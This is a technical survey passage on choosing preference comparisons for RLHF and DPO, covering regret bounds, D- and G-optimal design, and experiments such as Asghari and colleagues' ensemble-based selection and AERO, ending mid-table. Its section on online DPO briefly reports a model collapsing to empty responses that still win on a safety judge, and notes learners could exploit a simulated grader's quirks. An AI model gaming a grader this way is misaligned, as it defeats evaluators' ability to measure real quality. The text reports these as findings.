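A pair can have even odds and still be uninformative. Two identical drafts have p = 0.5, but z is zero, so the learner learns nothing from the answer. If the drafts differ in one feature by s and the user's weight on it is 1, the information about that weight is s² × p(1 − p). This is 0.20 at s = 1, peaks at 0.44 near s = 2.4, and falls to 0.005 at s = 10. The most informative pair for this weight is therefore one where the better draft wins about 92% of the time.

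### When utilities cover a wide range

Many proofs replace p(1 − p) with its smallest value over all possible pairs. Researchers often write kappa for 1 divided by that value. If utilities range from −S to S, kappa is about e^(2S), or 22,000 at S = 5. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reports that several earlier algorithms for utilities that are weighted sums of features have total regret of order kappa × d × √T.

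The exponential factor can be real rather than an artefact of the proof, because some learners choose comparisons that one answer almost always wins. Suppose a learner compares every new draft with the same weak one, whose utility is 0. A draft with utility 5 wins 99.3% of these comparisons, and a draft with utility 6 wins 99.8%. Telling the two good drafts apart with 95% confidence takes about 1,400 comparisons for each. If the learner compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 10 comparisons are enough.

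Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that many methods for training language models compare a response from the current model with one from the original model, which soon loses almost every time, so the comparisons reveal little. They instead keep one opponent fixed while training a new model to beat it nearly as often as the best model would. The best model would almost always beat a weak opponent, so the new model must be noticeably better than that opponent. The new model then becomes the next opponent. About R repetitions, where R is the range of utility, produce an opponent strong enough to make the comparisons informative.

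The number of comparisons then grows like R⁷ instead of exponentially in R. This was the first polynomial bound for this problem, but R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21. The advice to use a strong opponent is more useful than the bound.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead choose both options together. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair that maximizes

estimated utility of y + estimated utility of y′ + uncertainty about the difference between them

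The uncertainty is zero for two identical options, so the algorithm tends to choose different ones early on. As it learns, both options get close to the best, where p is near 0.5 and each answer is informative. Total regret is of order d√T + kappa × d³, ignoring logarithms. The first term matches a lower bound, so Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as scores.

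The second term is still very large. With ten features and S = 5, regret can't exceed 10 per round. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the earlier bounds are uninformative for the first 480 million rounds and the new one for the first 2.2 million. Performance in simulations was much better than these bounds suggest. With 30 options and ten features, GINOP had lower regret over 2,000 rounds than three earlier methods.

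### D-optimal and G-optimal design

A learner with a separate teaching phase doesn't need to show good drafts while it learns, so it can use methods from experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements. If H is the total information from all the comparisons so far, the variance of the estimated difference in utility for a pair with feature difference z is approximately zᵀH⁻¹z.

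D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H. This shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights, because the volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√det(H). G-optimal design minimizes the largest zᵀH⁻¹z over all pairs, which shrinks the widest prediction interval. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that if p(1 − p) were the same for every pair, both criteria would lead to equally good ways of dividing a large number of comparisons among the pairs, though they can still lead to different choices for the next comparison.

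For example, suppose the email assistant estimates the user's weights as 1.3 for warmth and 3 for completeness, with independent standard errors of 0.6 and 1. It can ask about one of four pairs. The intervals in the table extend two standard errors either way. Asking about a pair multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z, which gives the last column.

| Pair | Difference in warmth, completeness | Estimated utility difference | Interval | p(1 − p) | Growth of determinant |
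|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 | 0.045 | 4.5% |
| B | 1, 0 | 1.30 | 0.10 to 2.50 | 0.168 | 6.1% |
| C | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.18 | −0.64 to 1.00 | 0.248 | 4.2% |
| D | 0.2, −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.27 | 0.250 | 0.6% |

A D-optimal learner asks about pair B, while a G-optimal learner asks about pair A, which has the widest interval, even though the learner is already 95% sure of the answer. Asking about A lowers the largest variance from 1 to 0.96, and asking about B doesn't lower it.

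### Active preference optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the widest-interval rule to choose prompts as well as responses. Their algorithm, APO, repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z.
3. Choose the prompt whose pair has the largest value of all.
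4. Ask the user about that pair.

After T comparisons, APO averages the weights from all rounds and picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Das and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the utility lost on the worst prompt is at most of order d × √(kappa/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the length of the weight vector. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves this bound.

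They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In their example, there are N prompts with two responses each, and on all but one prompt the better response has more of feature 1. On the remaining prompt, the better response has less of feature 1 but more of feature 2, which matters more to the user. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt, attributes all the utility to feature 1, and picks the wrong response on that prompt. APO would select the odd prompt by its second question because the other prompts give no information about feature 2.

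The wrong response loses 9.2 units of utility, but on only one prompt in 10,000, so the average loss over all prompts is about 0.001. Random choice is therefore a serious problem if a rare prompt, such as one about a medical emergency, matters a lot, but a minor one if the developer cares about typical performance.

Das and colleagues believe that the factor √kappa is unavoidable when the goal is utility rather than win probability. Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since removed kappa from the leading term of total regret, also measured in utility. Their learner has the same set of options in every round and can concentrate on the best ones, whereas APO has to get every prompt right. The newer result therefore doesn't establish whether APO can avoid the factor √kappa.

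### Does the interval already exclude zero?

In the table, the intervals for pairs A and B don't include zero, so the learner can already be fairly sure which draft the user prefers in each. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and G-optimal rules still use questions on such pairs, because these rules are based on how wide an interval is and not on where it lies.

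Zhao and Jun's goal is to identify the preferred response in every pair of a fixed collection, with probability at least 1 − delta. Their greedy algorithm asks about the pair with the largest

width of the interval on either side of the estimate − |estimated utility difference|

This value is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is −1 for pair A, −0.1 for B, 0.64 for C and 0.27 for D, so the learner asks about C. Uncertainty sampling would choose D, which has the smallest estimated difference, even though its interval is already narrow.

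The greedy rule can need far fewer comparisons than the widest-interval rule. Suppose there are d pairs and each tests a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number epsilon. Under the widest-interval rule, the learner asks about all the pairs almost equally often, so it needs on the order of d/epsilon² comparisons. Under the greedy rule, it stops asking about each easy pair once that pair's interval excludes zero, so it needs on the order of d + 1/epsilon². With d = 100 and epsilon = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

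Zhao and Jun also derive the best way to divide questions among pairs if the true weights w* were known. It minimizes the largest value, over all pairs, of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·w*)²

where H is now the average information per question. They call the minimum rho*. For a single pair, it is about 5 if the utility difference is 1 and about 400 if the difference is 0.1. The denominator is what G-optimal design lacks. It allows a wide interval for a pair with a large difference in utility and requires a narrow one for a near-tie.

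The true weights are unknown, so a second algorithm approximates this division in stages. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up, then repeatedly estimates the weights, divides the next questions among the undecided pairs, and drops pairs whose estimated difference is above a threshold that halves each time. At the end, the algorithm asks all the questions from these stages again and fits the final weights to the new answers, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers used.

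The number of comparisons is of order rho* times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the intervals valid. This is the first guarantee for the problem that adapts to how hard the given pairs are, but the extra terms are very large. With ten features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the warm-up formula gives at least 2.5 million comparisons, or 25,000 per pair. With that many independent answers, a majority vote on each pair would be reliable as long as the better response wins at least 51.3% of the time.

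For the lower bound, Zhao and Jun consider every alternative set of weights that would reverse at least one preference. A reliable learner must collect enough answers to rule out all of them, including the one hardest to distinguish from the true weights. The minimum number of answers matches the rho* term up to logarithms and a factor that depends on B, the largest difference in utility in any pair. This factor is 2.8 at B = 3, 19 at B = 5 and about 2,750 at B = 10, so the exponential dependence on the range of utility reappears.

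Zhao and Jun compared their methods with random choice, APO, D-optimal design, uncertainty sampling and a method for streaming data. They used a public dataset of choices between chatbot responses and learned only the weights on a frozen language model's features. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. When they used the learned weights to pick the best of eight new responses, the greedy rule's lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the comparisons with other methods were not statistically clear.

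One experiment tested a practical version of the staged algorithm, with a much shorter warm-up, on 100 simulated pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had clear preferences. The other 40 had slight ones, and their feature differences varied in just two directions. After about 10,000 comparisons and again after 20,000, the staged algorithm had settled more pairs than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did by far the worst because it kept asking about the slight preferences and learned little about the other features.

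### Should the learner seek out near-ties?

These rules conflict on near-ties. Uncertainty sampling chooses the pair with the smallest estimated difference. The greedy rule also favours small differences, but only while the interval is wide. The widest-interval rule ignores the size of the difference, and in the table it chooses the pair with the largest difference.

A committee can select either pair D or pair A, depending on how it measures disagreement. Suppose its members' weights vary as much as the standard errors in the table. If the members vote for one draft in each pair, they disagree most about pair D, where about 40% vote against the draft favoured by the overall estimate. If they instead predict the difference in utility between the two drafts, their predictions vary most for pair A, although nearly all of them favour the same draft.

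Much of the conflict comes from different goals. If four drafts have utilities of 5, 4, 0.1 and 0, a learner that must rank every pair has to compare the last two. The better one wins only 52.5% of the time, so this takes about 1,080 answers for 95% confidence. A learner that only has to find the best draft can ignore that pair and rank the top two with about 10 answers. Zhao and Jun defend ranking every pair by arguing that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just pick a winner. This makes sense if the reward model will later score mediocre responses during training, but it's less convincing for an assistant that shows one draft.

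Near-ties between good drafts matter more to a learner that is trying to find the best option or improve a model. GINOP favours pairs in which both options have high estimated utility, and Chen and colleagues' method keeps strengthening the opponent. Neither needs to settle a near-tie between two bad drafts. Even these learners can eventually ignore near-ties between the best drafts, since choosing a draft with a utility of 4.99 over one with a utility of 5 loses only 0.01 in utility.

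Some rules for DPO training choose pairs with large estimated margins to look for the model's confident mistakes. The gradient of the log-likelihood is (a − p)z, where a is the label (0 or 1), p is the predicted probability that a = 1, and z is the feature difference. A label that contradicts a 95% prediction therefore gives a gradient 0.95 times the size of the feature difference, compared with 0.5 times for a toss-up. The model's estimate implies that such a label comes only one time in 20, so the strategy makes most sense when the model is overconfident.

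### Comparing whole trajectories

A user may find it easier to compare two complete attempts by a robot than to judge each movement. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. They give each trajectory a feature vector by adding up the features of its steps, with later steps counting less. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two trajectories' vectors.

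Long trajectories can make the answers too predictable. Suppose one robot is better than another by 0.1 at every step, because of a single feature with a weight of 1. Over 100 steps, the differences add up to 10, and the information about the weight is 0.005, by the calculation above. Over 24 steps, they add up to 2.4, and the comparison gives almost 100 times as much information.

Another difficulty is that the learner can't pick an arbitrary trajectory. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that produces it. Searching for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative is computationally intractable in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomness instead:

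1. Estimate the weights from the comparisons so far.
2. Draw random weights around the estimate, with more spread where the uncertainty is greater.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask the user which trajectory is better.

Total regret is of order √(kappa × d³ × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. A version that only explores needs on the order of kappa × d³/epsilon² comparisons to find a policy within epsilon of the best.

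Asking a person after every round is impractical, so the second algorithm collects a batch of trajectories before asking any questions. The batch ends when the potential information, measured by a determinant, has grown by a set factor. The algorithm then uses a greedy D-optimal rule to select pairs from the batch, and stops once they provide as much information as labelling every pair would. Several people can answer a batch at the same time. With ten features, trajectory feature vectors of length at most 10, and batches that end when the determinant doubles, 10,000 rounds need at most about 170 batches.

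The regret bound gets worse by only a constant factor. In the worst case, regret of order √T still requires a number of comparisons proportional to T, so no selection rule can guarantee large savings. In a simulated cart-and-pole balancing task, however, the version with D-optimal selection used far fewer comparisons than the other two and performed best. The preferences came from the task's reward function, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could compare the trajectories reliably.

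### Adding comparisons to labels

A learner can ask far fewer questions when it combines comparisons with labels. Suppose 1,000 drafts, plotted by their two features, are evenly spaced around a circle. The user accepts a draft if its weighted score is above an unknown threshold, which may be so high that she accepts only one. With labels alone, the assistant has to check about 500 drafts on average to find that one, much as in the earlier example where the user accepted only a short interval of formality scores.

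With comparisons, the assistant can find the best draft first. Each comparison shows which side of a line the user's weight vector lies on. If the assistant chooses pairs that halve the remaining range of directions, it needs about 10 comparisons to find the draft with the highest score. A label on that draft then shows whether she accepts any draft at all. If she does, the accepted drafts form an unbroken arc around the best one, and the assistant can find each end with about nine more labels. The total is about 30 questions instead of hundreds.

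Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) generalized this idea in *Active Classification with Comparison Queries*. They consider rules that accept an example if a weighted sum of its features is above a threshold, and the learner can ask which of two examples the user likes more. They prove that the learner can infer the labels of all n examples from a number of questions that grows roughly like log n if no example is too close to the boundary or if each example has a short numerical description. Without either condition, the number of questions can grow in proportion to n.

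The circle example assumes that the user never makes a mistake, but she is most likely to make one when two answers are nearly tied. It also requires her comparisons to use the same scale as her labels. This is plausible when she compares restaurants or drafts of one email. It is much less plausible when she compares a note to a friend with a letter to a client, because she can judge whether each is fit to send without clearly preferring either.

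## Does choosing the comparisons pay off in training language models?

The theory of choosing comparisons mostly assumes fixed features and a fixed set of options. When a developer trains a language model, both change as the model learns. The goal also differs, because the developer wants better responses and not just better estimates of utility.

Two papers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether choosing the comparisons helps. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that choosing pairs had no consistent advantage over using random ones.

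### Earlier attempts

Researchers have used disagreement among reward models to choose comparisons since the early days of RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human comparisons, asking people about the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with language models. Its best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward models at random and compares each one's highest-scoring response. This method performed well with far fewer queries. However, the answers were used to train only the reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

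Muldrew and colleagues (2024) applied active selection to DPO with active preference learning, which uses the language model itself to score prompts and pairs. Asghari and colleagues estimate the savings in this earlier literature at a factor of two to five.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their learner repeats four steps:

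1. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, have 100 versions of the reward model predict the chance that a user prefers one to the other.
3. Ask about the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. Update the reward model and then the language model.

The 100 versions are small networks that share one large network's representation of the text, so together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each also contains a random component that training never changes, which helps their predictions differ on unfamiliar responses.

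In one example, the task is to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a choice between them would show at most a preference in wording. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral".

A simulator supplied the choices, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers measured how often the simulator preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their learner matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices.

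They also project that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. To get this figure, they fitted each learning curve with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for their learner as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices they tested, so the thousandfold figure deserves much less weight than the tenfold one.

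### How much comes from updating online?

Offline RLHF collects all the choices between the starting model's responses before training. The new learner updates after every 64 choices, so the responses being compared soon improve. It also selects which pairs to compare. The tenfold gain is the combined effect of both changes.

To separate the effect of updating online from that of choosing pairs, Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that asks about two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the pairs improved results further. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also interprets the curves as showing that online updating alone explains only part of the improvement. Asghari and colleagues don't report how many choices the online version needs to match 200,000 offline ones, so the exact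 size of each gain is unknown. The two gains multiply. If the online version needed 50,000 choices, for example, updating online would account for a factor of 4 and choosing pairs for a factor of 2.5.

They also tried periodic RLHF, which retrains after every 25,600 choices. That comparison can't help explain the result at 20,000 choices, because by then it has not yet collected any choices on an updated model's responses.

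Online training worked this well only with a small correction. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. The update raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the predicted chance that the response beats the other one in its pair. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to this quantity, which they call an affirmative nudge. With p = 0.7 for the better response and a nudge of 0.05, its value rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the worse response's value rises from −0.20 to −0.15. The nudge prevented the decline without a lower learning rate.

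Fresh feedback can also help when the choice of examples makes no difference. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. They repeatedly collected written critiques of the model's latest stories and used them to retrain a weaker grader, which guided the training. This achieved about 80% of the improvement available from direct expert grading, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments.

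In a separate test, Ye and Benton put a few expert critiques in the grader's prompt instead of retraining it. They tried choosing critiques of the stories on which the grader's own scores varied most, and of the stories on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method brought the grader closer to the expert than choosing stories at random. But a prompt has room for only five or ten full critiques, so this result is weak evidence about choosing thousands of examples for training.

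### Random pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues compared chosen pairs with random ones while the language model learned online in both cases, a comparison that the tenfold figure leaves out. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each task. Their selection rule, which follows Muldrew and colleagues, keeps the prompts for which the model's own responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio that DPO uses as a score.

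On prompts that test harmlessness, chosen pairs and random pairs each led to a higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and judge. On general instructions, random pairs did better in six of nine combinations. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the change, in percentage points, on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, chosen |
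|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions, Gemma 2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

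Choosing the comparisons helped most clearly with Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where it prevented a collapse in general ability. With random pairs, the average loss was 9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is roughly what we would see if one of the three runs lost 28 points and the other two barely changed. But choosing doesn't reliably prevent collapse, since some runs with chosen pairs collapsed on general instructions.

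Win rates can stay high despite such a collapse. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver, a reward model trained to judge safety, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, with all 16 sampled responses empty after 500 steps. The win rate was still above 70%, presumably because an empty response is harmless.

Choosing the comparisons was also slow. Each cycle of asking and updating took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra three minutes would matter less if people did the labelling, since they might take longer than that to read the responses. Asghari and colleagues' method should add relatively little time, because their random baseline also generates 16 responses per prompt and the 100 extra networks are small.

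### Two different ideas of a good question

The table compares the two set-ups.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline comparison | Offline RLHF | Online DPO with random pairs |
| What the learner chooses | One pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Disagreement among 100 reward networks | Unpredictability of the model's own responses |
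| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Training data | Up to 200,000 choices | 10,000 examples per task |
| Judge | Simulated | Simulated |

The selection rules favour different pairs. Suppose the email assistant can ask about one of two pairs of drafts. For pair A, half of the reward networks give the first draft a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%. For pair B, all of them give the first draft 98%. Asghari and colleagues' rule picks A, while a rule based on the largest predicted difference picks B. A model's responses can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences, for example because there are many equally good ways to greet someone.

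Oh and colleagues' result is good evidence against one selection rule for DPO but weaker evidence about rules based on ensemble disagreement. They acknowledge testing only one active method. They also used far less data than Asghari and colleagues, whose gain grows with the number of choices.

But ensemble disagreement isn't always a good guide either. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs. Thirty language models responded to each of about 60,000 prompts, and a language model judged the pairs. The researchers used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gain in average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for six of the methods.

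| Method | Pair it selects | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The least certain choice probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Favourites of two plausible reward models | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap in quality, estimated optimistically | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | One plausible reward model's favourite and another's least favourite | 0.127 | 0.312 |
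| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax is similar to Asghari and colleagues' rule, but with DPO it did worse than random pairs. For the reward model it did slightly better than random, by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling, which had worked best for Dwaracherla and colleagues, did worse than random for both DPO and the reward model. It found good responses but tended to compare two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

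DeltaUCB and DRTS are methods for finding pairs in which one response is much better than the other. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to do as well as with the original dataset.

DeltaQwen achieved the highest DPO score without querying the judge. It always treats the response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters as better than the response from one with 0.6 billion. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore comes from clear contrasts between responses rather than from information about what the judge prefers. DeltaQwen's lead depends on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. On the other three, its average gain was 0.077, compared with 0.083 for DRTS. It was also by far the worst of the six methods for training a reward model, and it did much worse with two alternatives to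 DPO.

### Why a separate reward model may matter

With DPO, each pair has to be both informative for the user to compare and useful for training. With a separate reward model, these can be different pairs. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the user's choice updates the reward model, which then scores all 16 responses. The language model learns from the pair the user saw and from the pair of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It then learns from two more pairs of high- and low-scoring responses for each of 64 new prompts. A batch of 64 choices can therefore produce up to 256 different training pairs, most with the large gaps in quality that worked well for Melikidze and colleagues.

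Asghari and colleagues also tried training the language model directly, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method. Sharpe-ratio selection (2025) and ActiveDPO (2026) also train the model directly, so this result is a reason for caution about them, though it isn't a test of either.

Large gaps may help DPO, but Oh and colleagues' rule, which also selects for large differences, brought no consistent gain. This is probably because their differences come from the model being trained, so most of the chosen labels may only confirm what it has already learned and barely change it. Melikidze and colleagues estimate the gap with a separate ensemble and then train a fresh model. At the start, that model's implicit reward scores both responses in every pair equally, so a clear contrast leads to a large update. Their 30 source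 models also probably vary much more in quality than 16 responses from one model.

### Asking only about some prompts

So far, the successful methods have used one question per prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) saves labels by leaving some prompts to the reward model. It samples 20 responses to each prompt and has each member of an ensemble vote for the best one. It then splits the prompts into two groups at the point that best separates high disagreement from low.

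When disagreement is high, the method asks the judge to compare two responses. The first is the response that a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest, and the second is the one whose difference in utility from the first varies most across the ensemble. When disagreement is low, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's, so that it doesn't learn from its own predictions.

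Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO on random pairs and with SEA, a 2024 method that also chooses pairs using an ensemble and fills in some labels itself. The table gives the final AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the number of labels in brackets. Each score is the length-adjusted percentage of responses that a separate judge preferred to a fixed set of reference responses.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
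|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO had already reached a score of 40.6 after 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number online DPO used to reach 40.5. This comparison uses a single run of each method. On the smallest model, the scores of AERO and SEA are too close to show that either is better, but AERO used 40% fewer labels.

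AERO also trains on labels that don't come from the judge, so these gains don't come from choosing alone. To isolate the effect of choosing, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. In three runs with the smallest model, the full method had a higher average win rate than this random version at every number of labels they could compare. This is the most direct evidence here that the choice of prompts matters once training is online, though it comes from one small model.

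AERO also discards pairs for which the ensemble members, on average, predict a nearly even choice. This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who argue that near-ties are informative. Removing the filter lowered performance only slightly, and only in the second half of training. The judge in this experiment always gave the same answer to the same question. People answer near-ties less consistently, so the filter might matter more with them.

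All of these experiments used simulated judges, so none shows whether people can answer the selected questions reliably. Asghari and colleagues' simulator at least makes random errors, but it also graded the final model, so a learner could score higher by fitting the simulator's quirks. This is less of a concern for AERO, which was evaluated by a separate judge on AlpacaEval 2.

### Expert labels for ads

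Google has tested active selection with real experts, although they labelled single examples instead of comparing pairs. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the company's advertising division trains language models to detect unsafe ads, such as clickbait. The process has four steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless, following a written description.
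2. A clustering program groups the ads within each label.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the system finds very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. The developers use some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeat the process.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

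| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved substantially, and the smaller one did about as well as before with a tiny fraction of the labels. Krause and Chang report that production systems with larger models have used up to 10,000 times less data without losing quality.

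It is hard to say how much of this came from choosing the ads. The experts' labels were also much better. The crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and 0.78. About 40% of the experts' examples were violations, compared with 5% of the crowd's. The test ads came from the same selection process as the experts' training examples, which may have favoured the models trained on those examples.

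In a fairer baseline, the experts would have labelled random ads. This baseline would probably have done badly on clickbait, because fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain four or five at most. Some selection was clearly necessary, but a much simpler method might have produced much of the gain, such as sending the experts a random sample of ads, half of which the first model had labelled clickbait and half harmless.

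## What does a question cost, and when and whom should the learner ask?

Google's switch to a few hundred expert labels would have saved money even if each had cost 200 times as much as a crowd label. Most savings from choosing which questions to ask are far smaller, so a modest rise in the cost of each answer can cancel them out.

### Fewer questions can cost more

Suppose a company can teach its email assistant equally well in any of four ways. The numbers of answers and minutes below are assumed for this example.

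| Source of answers | Answers needed | Extra minutes per answer | Total extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 600 | 1 | 10 hours |
| Chosen comparisons | 400 | 2 | 13.3 hours |
| Edits by paid annotators | 250 | 4 | 16.7 hours |
| Edits users make anyway | 250 | 0 | 0 hours |

The comparisons the learner chooses take twice as long to answer as random ones because the drafts are hard to tell apart. The learner needs a third fewer answers, but the total answering time rises by a third. Choosing comparisons would save time only if the learner needed fewer than 300 answers.

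Users also spend time on the edits in the last row, but they would spend it even if the assistant learned nothing. That time is therefore a cost of the poor draft, as Misra and colleagues treat edit distance, rather than a cost of asking.

### Ask or act?

A deployed assistant can ask the user to compare two drafts or give her just one. Asking is worth considering only if the confidence interval for the difference in utility between the drafts includes zero, as in Zhao and Jun's choice of pairs. Otherwise, her answer is unlikely to change which draft the assistant shows.

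Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm called AURORA. For each new context, it does the following:

1. Find all the preference functions that fit the answers so far well enough.
2. List every option that is the best according to at least one of these functions.
3. If the list has only one option, use it without asking.
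4. Otherwise, pick two options from the list, ask which is better, and update.

At first, AURORA picks the two options at random. Once its estimated total regret is of order √(AT), where A is the number of options and T the number of rounds, it favours options that look good. When preferences come from a utility function, it picks each option other than the estimated best with probability 1/(A + gamma × g), where g is how far that option's estimated utility falls below the best. It picks the best option with the remaining probability. With three options, gamma = 20, and gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, it picks the best option with probability 72% and the others with probabilities 20% and 8%.

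*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses an uncertainty threshold instead. Its algorithm, APPO, picks one option at random as a baseline and finds the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over that baseline. If the uncertainty about the difference between the two is below the threshold, APPO acts without querying the user and does not update. Otherwise, it draws an option from its current policy, asks the user to compare it with the baseline, and updates.

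### What happens when the best options are close

The guarantees for both algorithms depend on the gap Delta, the smallest difference in utility between the best option and the next best in any context. Sekhari and colleagues require a single best option in every context, while Ji and colleagues allow exact ties for first place. The table gives the order of each bound, omitting logarithms and AURORA's confidence parameter. D measures the complexity of the possible preference functions and is roughly d when they are weighted sums of d features.

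| | AURORA | APPO |
|---|---|---|
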